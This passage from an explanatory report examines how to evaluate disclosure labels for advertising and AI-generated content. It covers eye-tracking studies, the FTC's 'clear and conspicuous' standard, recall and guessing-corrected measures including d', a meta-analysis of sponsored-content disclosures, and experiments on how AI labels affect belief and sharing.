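The share who looked was also far higher than the share who understood. In the second experiment, 17% of readers identified the article as advertising. If the three groups were about the same size, about 63% of readers looked at a label, so at least seven in ten of those who looked failed to recognise the advertisement. Looking still helped, since Wojdynski and Evans found that it explained part of the effect of the label's position on recognition.

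The label at the bottom also shows why time to first fixation deserves more attention than it gets. Readers who look at a label under an article have usually already read the article. Nathaniel Evans, Wojdynski's co-author, pointed out that people who learn this late that they have been reading an advertisement may feel deceived. Similarly, someone who finds "AI-generated" under a news picture has already formed a view of what happened. A label that 60% of viewers see is therefore less useful if they see it ten seconds later.

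### Labels in a feed

Facebook began labelling political advertisements with the name of whoever paid for them in 2018. Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 120 people who each saw one of three versions of the disclosure. People looked at the new version, but its wording did not help them work out who had paid. Eye tracking alone would have made Facebook's change look like a success.

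Jost and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in Germany, in a study that let people scroll. They had 177 students browse a made-up Facebook feed of seven posts, one of which was an advertisement by a political party. Some students saw Facebook's older disclaimer, the word "Sponsored". Others saw the newer one, which adds who paid. A third group saw the newer disclaimer's wording in a blue frame around the post, which the researchers designed to stand out. Afterwards the students said how many of the posts were sponsored, and the correct answer was one.

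| Disclaimer | Looked at it | Gave the right answer | Right, among those who looked | Right, among those who didn't look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 36% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| "Sponsored", with who paid | 41% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| The same words in a blue frame | 43% | 49% | 73% | 30% |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its other figures. The blue frame barely changed how many people looked at the words, but it made a very large difference to how many knew afterwards that they had seen a sponsored post. Judged by fixations alone, the frame would have seemed nearly useless.

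Jost and colleagues conclude that more visible disclaimers don't attract more looks, but their data are too limited to support that. Only about 35 people saw the framed version, so the true share who would look at it could be anywhere from 28% to 59%. They also tested the oldest disclaimer in February 2019 and the other two at the end of that year, so participants were not randomly assigned among all three.

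The frame may also have reached people who never looked directly at the words. Peripheral vision is poor for reading but quite good at picking up colour and shape, which can be enough to recognise a familiar badge. *Blending in or standing out?* discusses banner blindness, a related habit in which web users learn to skip anything that looks like an advertisement. To do that, they must first register the item in some way. By this argument, people may rarely look at a familiar label because they already know what it says.

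The table gives this only modest support. Of the 20 or so people who didn't look at the framed words, six answered correctly. Perhaps three would have if they had done only as well as the non-lookers in the other two groups. That is a difference of only about three people, some of whom may have guessed.

This objection is easy to test. If people pick up a label from the corner of the eye, a group shown the label should know more than a group not shown it, even when hardly anyone fixates it. In the television experiment, the scores with and without the logo were nearly the same, at 4.20 and 4.17. Few viewers probably knew what "PP" meant, and for now AI icons are probably closer to that logo than to the word "Sponsored". That could change as people get used to the icons, and a fixation rate from 2026 might then understate how many people notice them.

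The Instagram study had the most lifelike feed of these experiments. Researchers in Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal had 152 daily Instagram users, mostly young adults, scroll at their own pace through up to 29 posts, eight of them real advertisements, for at most one minute and 50 seconds. People made about 5.0 fixations on each sponsored post and 6.5 on each ordinary one, and spent about 7% less time on the sponsored ones.

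The researchers then asked whether people who looked early at the "Sponsored" label, or at a button such as "Shop now", spent less time on the rest of the post. They conclude that they did, and report significant effects in 24 of 31 tests. But each of the 31 analyses tested four patterns of looking, which makes about 128 tests by the researchers' own count, and 24 of 128 is 19%. Chance would produce only about six significant results, so the effect may well be real. Only ten of the 24 concerned people who looked at the label first, while 13 concerned people who looked at the button first. Viewers also chose where to look, and someone already bored by a post may be more likely to look at its edges.

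### Watching people who know it

Participants in all of these studies went somewhere to have their eyes tracked, and people who know that a researcher is recording their gaze may not behave as they do at home. Boerman and colleagues recruited students for an eye-tracking study of how people watch television. Jost and colleagues told participants that they would record their gaze. In the children's study, the trackers were built into the screen, so the researchers could measure attention without making the device obvious, but each child first had to follow a dot with their eyes. In the Instagram study, participants sat in front of a 24-inch monitor instead of holding a phone, while other equipment recorded their skin response and facial expressions.

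Nobody has shown which way this pushes the results. Students who have agreed to take part in a study probably pay more attention than they would at home, and the ones in the television study rated their own attention at 5.8 out of 7. That would make the shares who looked too high. But some of the Instagram participants said the posts weren't about things they usually cared about, and bored people may scroll faster than normal.

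The usual defence, and a fair one, is that none of the participants knew the study was about labels. This supports the comparisons between designs better than the percentages themselves. Even if being watched makes everyone a little more attentive, the sentence still beats the logo by 80 points. But a regulator requiring that, say, half of all viewers look at an AI label would be relying on the percentage itself, and a label that 50% of people look at in a laboratory might be seen by only 30% on a bus.

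### Asking people as well

Most researchers in this field don't rely on gaze alone. The studies above added questionnaires, and the FTC added interviews. For its *Blurred Lines* report, FTC staff interviewed 48 people and tracked their eyes as they used eight sets of web pages, four from search engines and four from media sites with native advertising, according to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. One group saw the original pages and the other saw pages with improved disclosures. The improvements were modest, such as replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad" or changing the font or background shading, according to the National Law Review's *reading between blurred lines*. More people recognised the advertisements on the improved pages, but a "significant percentage" still did not. The FTC acknowledged the statistical limits of a test with so few people.

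The interviews let researchers separate people who never looked from people who looked and drew the wrong conclusion. In the Instagram study, researchers also played back each participant's gaze over the feed and asked them why they had looked where they did. One participant had liked a post without realising it was an advertisement. When explaining how they recognised advertising, participants mentioned the picture itself 178 times (for instance, because it so obviously displayed a product), the disclosure 95 times, brand logos used as profile pictures 81 times, and buttons such as "Shop now" 77 times. A test that recorded only looks at the label would have missed most of the cues these people relied on.

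Explanations given during a replay can also be unreliable. Many participants struggled to remember what they had done in the feed, and the researchers acknowledge that people may invent a sensible reason when they see their eyes land on something. Someone who watches the dot marking their gaze cross the word "Sponsored" may honestly report having read it, even if they did not. It is safer to ask people what they saw before the replay, then compare their answers with the recording.

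The order also matters because participants will look for labels once an interviewer has mentioned them, so eye-tracking after that point no longer measures free viewing. To learn whether people notice a second AI label after seeing a first, a researcher has to track viewing of both before asking about either, and by then some participants will have forgotten the first.

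## The case for judging a disclosure by what people remember and understand

An eye tracker can show that someone looked at a notice, but a consumer-protection agency usually wants to know whether an advertisement left people with a false belief. In the United States, the FTC judges advertising disclosures by what viewers understand from them. Researchers who share that view test a disclosure by asking people questions after they have seen it.

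In an invented advertisement, an AI-generated man in a white coat recommends a supplement for sore joints, and a label reading "AI" stays in the corner throughout. If most viewers come away believing that a doctor recommended the supplement, the label has failed, however large it was and however many people looked at it. If most know that the doctor doesn't exist, the label appears to have worked, even if an eye tracker recorded few direct looks at it.

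Supporters can also point out that someone who can explain a label correctly ten minutes later has probably noticed, read and understood it. At a workshop summarised in the FTC staff report *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), the warnings researcher Michael Wogalter similarly argued that asking people what they remember helps to show whether they paid attention.

### The "clear and conspicuous" standard

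US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, and the FTC enforces the ban. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and is material, meaning important to someone's decision to buy or use the product. If an advertiser targets a particular group, such as children or people who are terminally ill, the FTC judges from the position of a reasonable member of that group.

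When an advertisement would mislead people without some extra piece of information, the advertiser must disclose that information "clearly and conspicuously". *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC staff's guidance on online advertising, says that whether a disclosure meets this standard depends on its "performance", meaning how consumers perceive and understand it within the whole advertisement. The guidance calls the result the net impression. A notice that people don't see or don't understand can't change the net impression, so it can't stop a claim from misleading them.

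At the workshop, the marketing researcher Manoj Hastak described a study that shows why the whole impression matters. He interviewed shoppers in a mall about replacement-window advertisements that promised results of "up to" a certain amount. People took away much the same message whether or not the advertisement also disclosed the average result. In a follow-up with a phone charger, disclosing the average result had some effect, and eye tracking confirmed that people looked at the disclosure.

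FTC staff wrote that the "ultimate test" of a disclosure is whether the information reaches consumers. Type size and position matter, but staff declined to set a formula. If a significant proportion of reasonable consumers seem to miss or misunderstand a disclosure, the advertiser should improve it. An advertiser who can't make a necessary disclosure clear on a particular platform shouldn't run the advertisement there.

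The definition in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) also depends on viewers, since a disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Its size, contrast, location and time on screen must make it stand out enough for people to notice, read and understand it easily. On social media and elsewhere online, it should also be unavoidable.

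In one of the FTC's examples, an influencer relies on a platform's built-in disclosure tool, which puts small white text on a light background, beside other text, in a post that lasts five seconds. The FTC considers this disclosure easy to miss, though it would meet China's two-second minimum. An English disclosure in an advertisement aimed at speakers of a foreign language also fails the FTC's standard, because the audience can't read it. A disclosure that is clear on a computer but unclear on a phone fails too.

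Under this standard, the same label can pass with one audience and fail with another. Defenders of display rules object to this, and businesses have made the same objection to the FTC. According to the law firm AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026*, they complained that the agency's 2024 rule on subscriptions left "clear and conspicuous" and other key terms unclear.

The standard is also less empirical in practice than it sounds. FTC staff value consumer tests but often judge what an advertisement implies by reading it. The influencer example includes no test, only an official's view of what people would miss. An FTC lawyer and a European inspector may therefore reach their verdicts in much the same way. The difference is that an American advertiser can't defend a disclosure by showing that it followed the staff's advice, because the guidance offers no safe harbour.

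The FTC wrote these rules for advertising, and they don't set a general standard for AI labels, but some of the staff's reasoning still applies. The staff warned that a symbol alone is unlikely to work as a link to a necessary disclosure, because people may take it for decoration. A Content Credentials icon that viewers have to tap for an explanation carries the same risk. Researchers can measure how often people misread the icon by asking them what it means.

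### What researchers ask

Suppose a researcher shows people a feed of 12 posts, one of which is the supplement advertisement labeled "AI-generated". She can then ask them about it in several ways.

| Test | Example question | What a good answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided recall | "What do you remember about the posts?" | Bringing the label to mind with no prompt |
| Aided recall | "Did any post have a notice about how it was made? What did it say?" | Bringing it to mind with a hint |
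| Recognition | "Which of these six labels did you see?" | Telling a label that appeared from ones that didn't |
| Advertising recognition, or its AI equivalent | "Was this an advertisement?" or "Did AI make this?" | A correct belief about the content, wherever it came from |
| Open comprehension | "What does this label tell you about the video?" | An explanation in the person's own words |
| Closed comprehension | "Which of these statements follows from the label?" | Picking the right statement from a list |

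The three memory tests, from hardest to easiest, are unaided recall, recall with a hint, and recognition. Unaided recall gives a low estimate of how many people noticed a label, because few mention it when they describe a feed. They talk about the content, such as the doctor and the sore joints. A hint helps people remember, but also encourages some to report a label they never saw. Recognition is easiest because the correct label is on the list people choose from, so the list has to include labels that never appeared, which researchers call foils.

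In advertising research, "recognition" can also mean realising that a piece of content is an advertisement. People can realise this from the product in the picture or the tone of the text, without having seen any label. Asking them whether the content was an advertisement therefore comes closest to measuring the net impression, but it can't show by itself what the label contributed.

Researchers learn most about comprehension when they let people answer freely. Sarah Farnsworth, whose firm tests the packaging of medicines sold without a prescription, told the FTC workshop that her interviewers read out a situation, listen to the person's answer and match it to a list of possible answers. The firm decides in advance which of these are correct and which are merely acceptable, so nobody can relax the marking after seeing the results. Closed questions are easier to mark, but people may pick up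 an answer from the options that they would never have thought of.

A person can repeat a label's words and still not understand it. Susan Kleimann, who redesigned the disclosures that American home buyers receive with a mortgage, tested whether people could use them. After 18 rounds of interviews, she gave 858 people at 20 locations either the old forms or the new ones and asked them to explain, compare and choose loans. A researcher testing an AI label could similarly ask people to apply it to a new case. For example, the researcher could show people a charity's picture of a flooded street, labeled "AI-modified", and ask whether the flood happened. The correct answer would be that they can't tell from the label.

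Researchers can easily forget to ask about what a label doesn't say, and people often get those questions wrong. Elizabeth Howlett, who studies nutrition labels, described a "health halo" around simple food icons, in which people may assume that a low-sodium food is also low in fat. A researcher who asked only about sodium could wrongly conclude that people understood the icon.

Asking people whether they read a disclosure is not a reliable way to find out if they did. Mariea Grubbs Hoy showed participants an advertisement for a prescription allergy medicine that included a statement of the drug's risks. Eighty percent said they had read at least half of the statement, but eye tracking showed that most had not. The workshop's panel on attention considered self-reports of attention unreliable but thought recall and recognition tests were useful.

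### Why the order of the questions matters

A question about labels reveals that there were labels. If the researcher asks "Did you see an AI label?" and then "Did AI make the doctor?", many people will work out the second answer from the first question. She should start with the most general question and become more specific:

1. What do you remember about the posts?
2. How do you think this video was made, and why do you think so?
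3. Did any post have a notice about how it was made?
4. Which of these labels did you see?
5. What does this label mean?

People answer the fifth question after seeing the label in a list, so it measures how well they understand the label when it is shown to them directly. That can be much better than their understanding while scrolling. The answers to the second question are closer to what they learned from the feed itself.

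Even this order doesn't solve the problem if she asks about several posts, because a question about how the first video was made puts people on their guard for the rest. She can avoid this by asking each person only one question, or asking about only one post, but she then needs many more people. Dan Goldstein, who studies how people understand numbers, told the FTC workshop that online panels have made this affordable. When each participant was expensive to recruit, he said, researchers asked too many questions, and some answers near the end made no sense.

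### Correcting for guesses

Some people report seeing labels that weren't there. In the YouTube experiment, nearly a quarter of the children who saw no notice reported seeing one. To allow for this, a researcher needs a control group that sees the same feed without the label.

Suppose 100 people see the labelled feed and 60 say they saw an AI label. Another 100 see the feed without the label, and 20 also say they saw one. The hit rate (H) is 60% and the false-alarm rate (F) is 20%. Assume that people who missed the label claim to have seen it as often as people who were never shown it. If 50 people in the first group really noticed the label, all 50 say yes, and so do 20% of the 50 who missed it, or 10 people. That accounts for the 60 who said yes, so the corrected rate, the share who really noticed the label, is 50%.

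Corrected rate = (H − F) / (1 − F) = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

Subtracting 20 from 60 would give 40%, which is too low because only people who missed the label make false claims about it. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group, the corrected 50% could be off by about 13 points either way, compared with 10 points for the uncorrected 60%.

The formula also works for multiple-choice questions. If 55% of people choose the right meaning from four options, and random guessing would produce 25%, the corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 40%. But few people choose at random, so a control group that never saw the label gives a better baseline than the number of options. If the right option sounds much more sensible than the others, the control group might choose it 45% of the time, and the corrected rate would be only 18%.

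This correction treats memory as all or nothing, but people often have only a vague sense of having seen something. Signal detection theory instead treats familiarity as a matter of degree. The label feels more familiar on average to people who saw it than to people who didn't, but the two groups overlap. People say they saw the label if it feels more familiar than some personal threshold. The index d' ("d prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that seeing the label made it no more familiar on average.

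To calculate d', the researcher converts both rates to z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve. A rate of 60% corresponds to 0.25 and a rate of 20% to −0.84, so d' is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1.

The two methods can disagree. In these invented groups, people remember the label equally well but differ in how ready they are to say yes.

| Invented group | Shown the label, say yes | Not shown it, say yes | Corrected rate | d' |
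|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 29% | 5% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Middling | 60% | 20% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Ready to say yes | 80% | 40% | 67% | 1.1 |

If the all-or-nothing assumption is wrong, a company could raise its corrected rate from 25% to 67% by wording the question to encourage a yes, even if people were no better informed. The corrected rate is easier for a regulator to interpret because it estimates a share of people. However, d' is safer for comparing tests whose participants or questions differ. A report that gives both raw rates lets readers calculate either measure.

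Foils provide another estimate of false alarms, but a weaker one. People who use Instagram every day have often seen "AI Info" and may pick it from a list even if the test feed didn't include it. If the foil is an odd phrase that no platform uses, hardly anyone will choose it, and the false-alarm rate will look too low. People in a control group are just as familiar with the real label and answer the same question, so their false alarms are a fairer guide.

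### The FTC's own test

The FTC's *Blurred Lines* study, published in December 2017, compared how well people recognised advertisements on original web pages and on versions with improved disclosures. The improvements raised recognition by 21 percentage points, according to the law firm DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018). FTC staff had used plainer words such as "Ad", moved labels above or to the left of the advertisement, darkened the text, changed the background and added borders. The gain was similar for search results and native advertising, and on phones and computers.

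Manatt reported that the improvements raised recognition by 10 to 45 points in 13 of the 17 advertisement conditions. With two groups of about 24 people, a gain of 10 points is two or three people, so the results for single advertisements are weak evidence. The combined effect was statistically significant. But another law firm, Covington, noted in *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) that the FTC changed several features at once and didn't test them separately. Most of the gain may have come from the word "Ad" or from the border.

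According to Loeb & Loeb (2018), also a law firm, the researchers relied mostly on participants' spontaneous comments, their answers to general questions about items on the page, and their eye movements. They asked only the final group directly whether they were looking at advertising. This kept the questions from giving away the answers, but someone then had to decide whether a comment like "I'd skip that one" meant that the person had spotted an advertisement. Covington pointed out that the study relied on its administrators' subjective judgement for this. An administrator who can see a large "Ad" label may be more likely to count a vague remark as recognition. Having a second person mark the transcripts without seeing the pages would guard against that.

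DWT reported that some participants thought any search result promoting a business was an advertisement, even if nobody had paid for it. Such a person would identify every advertisement correctly without learning anything from the labels. If the improved pages also made people more inclined to call unpaid results advertising, part of the 21-point gain would reflect greater suspicion rather than better recognition. Researchers can check this by also asking about unpaid results and measuring how often people mistake them for advertisements, which is the false-alarm rate.

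Participants also spent 21% less time looking at the advertisements with improved disclosures, though this was not correlated with recognition. Whatever the cause, the drop in viewing time gives advertisers a reason to prefer labels that people overlook.

### Persuasion knowledge and the 2020 meta-analysis

Many larger experiments have measured the same thing, usually calling it persuasion knowledge. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in 1994 to describe what people know about attempts to influence them, including the tactics advertisers use and how to respond to them. Adults build up this knowledge over their lives, and a disclosure is supposed to bring it to mind. For example, a viewer who reads "advertisement" under a glowing review already knows that the reviewer may have been paid to praise the product.

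*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) divides persuasion knowledge into recognising that content is advertising and understanding that it aims to sell something or change the audience's opinions. A child may know that a toy video is an advert without understanding that its maker wants them to want the toy.

They combined 61 papers based on 57 separate datasets, and left out studies that didn't compare a disclosure with no disclosure. That excluded Wojdynski and Evans's work on label position. The combined sample was 278,791 people, but the two results that matter most here come from far fewer, about 3,400 for recognition and 3,700 for understanding.

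Eisend and colleagues expressed each effect as a correlation, which is zero if a disclosure makes no difference. The average was 0.255 for recognising advertising and 0.257 for understanding its intent. If half of all participants recognised the advertising, a correlation of 0.255 would mean that 63% of those shown a disclosure recognised it, compared with 37% of those not shown one. The table below translates the main results in this way. The correlations include an adjustment for imprecise questionnaires, so the differences in raw answers would be a little smaller.

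| Studies included | Correlation with recognising advertising | Recognise it without a disclosure | Recognise it with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.255 | 37% | 63% |
| Disclosure uses the word "advertising" | 0.418 | 29% | 71% |
| Disclosure doesn't use it | 0.204 | 40% | 60% |
| Only viewers who were aware of the disclosure | 0.396 | 30% | 70% |
| Other or mixed samples | 0.209 | 40% | 60% |
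| Adults | 0.300 | 35% | 65% |
| Children and adolescents | 0.019 | 49% | 51% |

The wording made a large difference. Disclosures that named advertising had about twice as much effect on recognition as those that didn't. Disclosures that stated the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.203 for the others, though the higher figure comes from only six estimates. Eisend and colleagues found no significant difference in either part of persuasion knowledge according to when the disclosure appeared or how long it stayed on screen, but few studies had tested duration.

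The result for children is worrying because they know less about persuasion and probably need the help more. It is based on ten estimates, compared with 40 for adults, and the studies of children may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of content. Still, a regulator who tested a label only on adults would have no reason to assume that it informs children.

The effect of awareness is harder to interpret. Eisend and colleagues took it to mean that a disclosure works well only if people notice and remember it. But, as in the snack experiment, those who remember it may be the more attentive viewers.

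The effects also varied widely between studies. A standard statistic for how much studies disagree was 10,020 for the 50 recognition estimates, compared with about 49 expected if they all reflected one true effect and differed only by chance. Eisend and colleagues tested possible explanations one at a time, so a difference linked to the word "advertising" may instead come from bigger labels or older participants in the same studies. The average of 0.255 is therefore good evidence that disclosures can inform people, but it is a poor guide to how well any particular label will do so.

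Recognising an advertisement and understanding its intent correlated at only 0.34, so researchers can't use one as a measure of the other. Recognition mainly helped people remember the brand, while understanding lowered their opinion of it. A survey that asked only "Was this an advertisement?" would therefore not measure the understanding that made people more critical.

The equivalent of persuasion knowledge is harder to identify for an AI label. People have seen advertisements since childhood and broadly agree on what advertisers want. Their knowledge of AI tools is newer, varies more, and goes out of date as the tools change. A disclosure can only bring to mind what people already know, so a test of an AI label should also measure what they know about AI tools.

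### Forgetting a label that did its job

People who can't recall a label may still have seen it, and forgetting it sometimes does no harm. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" on the supplement advertisement may decide that the doctor is fake and scroll on. The next day, she remembers that the advertisement was dubious but not why. She would fail a recall test, although the label had worked. Another viewer might remember the doctor's advice and forget the label, which is the outcome regulators should worry about. Both would give the same answer to "Did you see a label?", so the researcher also has to ask what each believes about the doctor.

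The delay before the questions also affects the result. Goldstein's team, which tested ways to make figures in news articles easier to grasp, measured recall after five minutes and again after three months. Questions asked immediately give the best evidence of whether people noticed a label. Questions asked a day or a week later show whether people still remember the information when they might repeat the story. A label could do well on the immediate test and badly on the later one, so a result means little unless the delay is reported.

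Memory also depends on what people were doing when the disclosure appeared. In two experiments that Rebecca Balebako presented at the workshop, people used a quiz app with a privacy notice, in one on their own phones and in the other on a computer. Those who saw the notice before downloading the app answered questions about the notice correctly less often than those who saw it after installing the app. The first group may have paid less attention to the notice or had longer to forget it.

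Researchers can check whether people read something without testing their memory. In a study that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described to the workshop, participants had to sign an information sheet, which also asked them to initial it if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. Everyone signed, but people who received the sheet at their workstation were much more likely to initial it than those who received it at the payment window, which suggests that more of them had read it. The signatures alone would not have shown this difference. But this method only works if the text contains an instruction, and most AI labels are too short to include one.

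### Right answers that the label didn't supply

People can also pass a test without having used the label. Colin Campbell, who studies native advertising, told the workshop that the disclosures in one of his experiments seemed to work only when other signs of advertising were present. AI labels also appear alongside other clues. Viewers may notice the doctor's odd hands, or distrust any stranger who recommends a supplement, and correctly say that AI made him.

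Florian Schaub and his colleagues measured this kind of prior knowledge. Before testing shorter versions of a fitness tracker's privacy policy, they quizzed people who had not read the policy on what it contained. One shortened version left out the terms that at least 85% of people already knew, and the shortest left out those that at least 70% knew. Most people would have answered quiz questions about those terms correctly without reading the policy. The shortest version informed people significantly less well than the others, so people still needed to be told terms that a 70% majority already knew.

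The control group needed to correct for guessing also solves this problem. Suppose 70% of people who see the labelled advertisement say that AI made the doctor, and 55% of people who see it without the label say so too. The label accounts for only 15 of those 70 points. The formula that corrects for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), so the label informed about a third of the people who would otherwise have got it wrong.

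Even that could overstate the label's benefit, so the researcher should also include an unlabeled video of a real doctor in both feeds. Suppose 20% of people wrongly say that AI made the real doctor when no post in the feed is labeled, and 35% say so when the supplement advertisement is labeled. The label has then raised both the right answers about the fake doctor and the wrong answers about the real one by 15 points. People are no better at telling the two apart, and d' has fallen slightly, from 0.97 to 0.91. If the test had included only the fake doctor, the researcher would have concluded that the label worked.

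## The case for judging a disclosure by its effect on beliefs and choices

A viewer may remember the AI label on a supplement advertisement, explain it correctly and still order the tablets because a doctor seemed to recommend them. Many psychologists and political scientists who study misinformation would say the label had achieved little. They think people need information so that they can judge better, so a disclosure should be tested by whether it improves their judgements.

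Regulators give a similar reason for requiring labels. According to the European Commission's web page about the Code, *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content*, Article 50 addresses "risks of deception and manipulation". If people notice and understand a label but are still deceived, the label has not reduced that risk.

Testing beliefs and choices can also reveal harm that a recall test would miss. If patients remember that a clinic drafted its leaflet with a chatbot, and ignore the leaflet's accurate advice for that reason, the disclosure would still pass a recall test. Testing beliefs also lets a platform compare labels with other remedies, by measuring how much a label, a fact-check and a rule against recommending the post each reduce belief in the flood video.

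### What a label might be for

*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a framework for policymakers and platforms, advises them to decide what a label is for before designing it. It distinguishes between telling viewers how content was made and warning them that it may mislead. In practice, people expect labels to serve at least four purposes.

One goal of a disclosure is for people to know where the content came from. A viewer of the flood video should be able to say that AI made it, whatever they think of it. Another goal is for people to believe fewer falsehoods, so that fewer viewers think the street flooded. A third is for people to trust content to the right degree. This is harder because they have to believe the accurate AI-drafted leaflet as well as doubt the fake doctor.

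The last aim is to let people choose what they see. Some people dislike AI-made pictures and would rather skip them, whether or not what they show is true, and a label lets them do so. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked people who had just judged posts with AI labels whether they wanted such labels on real social media. About 76% did and 13.5% did not. This demand is a reason to provide labels even if they don't make anyone's judgement more accurate.

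A label can meet one aim and miss another. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages written with AI on 1,500 people. People who were told about the AI at the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they trusted the institution behind it as before. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. A health agency might omit the label if it mainly wanted people to learn the advice, but would keep it if it mainly wanted to protect its reputation for honesty.

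### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from randomised survey experiments. Researchers recruit a large group of people online, show some a post with a label and others the same post without one, and ask everyone the same questions. Because people are assigned to see the label at random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and attitudes to AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label is the likely cause.

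Researchers usually ask people how accurate the post is, whether they would share it, or whether they support the policy it describes. Some ask about the policy both before and after people read the message, so they can measure how much each person's opinion changed. This is more precise than comparing final opinions.

Researchers often report the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If a label lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a typical person who sees it believes the claim about as much as someone ranked 44th out of 100 people who didn't see it, counting up from the least convinced. A typical person who didn't see the label would rank 50th.

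These experiments isolate a label's effect well, but they are unlike ordinary browsing. Researchers often pay participants to consider a single post. Saying that you would share something also has no consequences, and people may act differently on their own phones.

### Lower belief and better judgement

As with the real and fake doctors, a label can change people's answers without helping them tell true posts from false ones. In the invented results below, people judge equal numbers of true and false posts, all made with AI.

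| Invented result | Believe the true posts | Believe the false posts | Judgements that are correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Label that spreads doubt evenly | 55% | 35% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Label that helps people tell them apart | 70% | 35% | 67.5% | 0.9 |
| Label that mainly damages true posts | 45% | 35% | 55% | 0.3 |

All three labels cut belief in the false posts by 15 points. Testing only false posts would make the labels look equally effective, although one helped, one made no overall difference and one did harm. The d' index, which earlier measured how well people remembered a label, here measures how well they distinguish true claims from false ones.

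The value of general suspicion also depends on how much AI-made content is false. The label that spreads doubt evenly would reduce correct judgements from 69% to 55.5% if 95 in every 100 AI-made posts were true, but raise them from 51% to 64.5% if 95 in every 100 were false. A survey experiment can't measure how much AI-made content is false, because the researcher chooses the mix of posts.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

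Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels about process, which describe how content was made, with labels about harm, which warn that it may mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, the post had either no label or one of four, which described it as AI-generated, as artificial, as manipulated, or as reviewed by fact-checkers and false. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

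The AI-generated label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for the false label and 0.27 for the manipulated label. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The AI-generated label had little effect on sharing, though. In the first experiment, it changed people's willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, while the three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share it. In the second, the change was 0.07, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that this could be what a platform wants if it aims to inform people and leave the choice to them. A platform trying to stop false images from spreading would need something stronger.

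In the second experiment, people also rated the AI-generated label as much more helpful than the plain harm warning for understanding how the image was made, by 0.65 standard deviations. By their account, then, the process label served its purpose well.

Every post in these experiments was misleading, so doubting it was always correct, and the results fill in only the false-posts column of the table above. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested both true and false headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false, which is closer to general doubt than to better judgement.

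Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed an experiment with images to tell these possibilities apart. They asked 1,354 people from the United States and the EU to judge whether news posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw posts with some labels wrong or missing.

Before collecting data, the researchers set out three ways in which labels might work. Labels might make people think harder about every post, make them think harder only about labelled posts, or lead them to assume that labelled posts are false. The results best fitted the last of these. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-made pictures,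 and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures. Across all the posts, d', which measures how well people told true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels made it harder to distinguish true claims from false ones. The evidence is thin, because the drop in d' was tiny and only just statistically significant. They also found too few real posts that paired a true claim with an AI-made picture, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. But with this many participants, a large improvement would probably have shown up, and none did.

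### Changing an opinion

A person can doubt an article's accuracy and still form the same view of the policy it describes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured both perceived accuracy and policy views in a survey of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The polling company had drawn them at random from postal addresses, so they represent the public better than the volunteers in most online panels.

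Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, and their interest in the policy fell by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. Their support for the policy barely changed (0.022 points on a five-point scale), and neither did their concern about misinformation in general.

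An average fall of 0.163 is small. It could mean that every reader reacted slightly, or that about one in six lowered their rating by a full point and the rest ignored the label. Wang and colleagues can't tell which happened, because none of the four questions they asked after the article was about whether people had seen the label.

They also gave a random half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. Perceived accuracy fell by roughly 0.08 points in this group, compared with 0.24 for the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the label's effect in 2024 was partly due to unfamiliarity and may have shrunk since.

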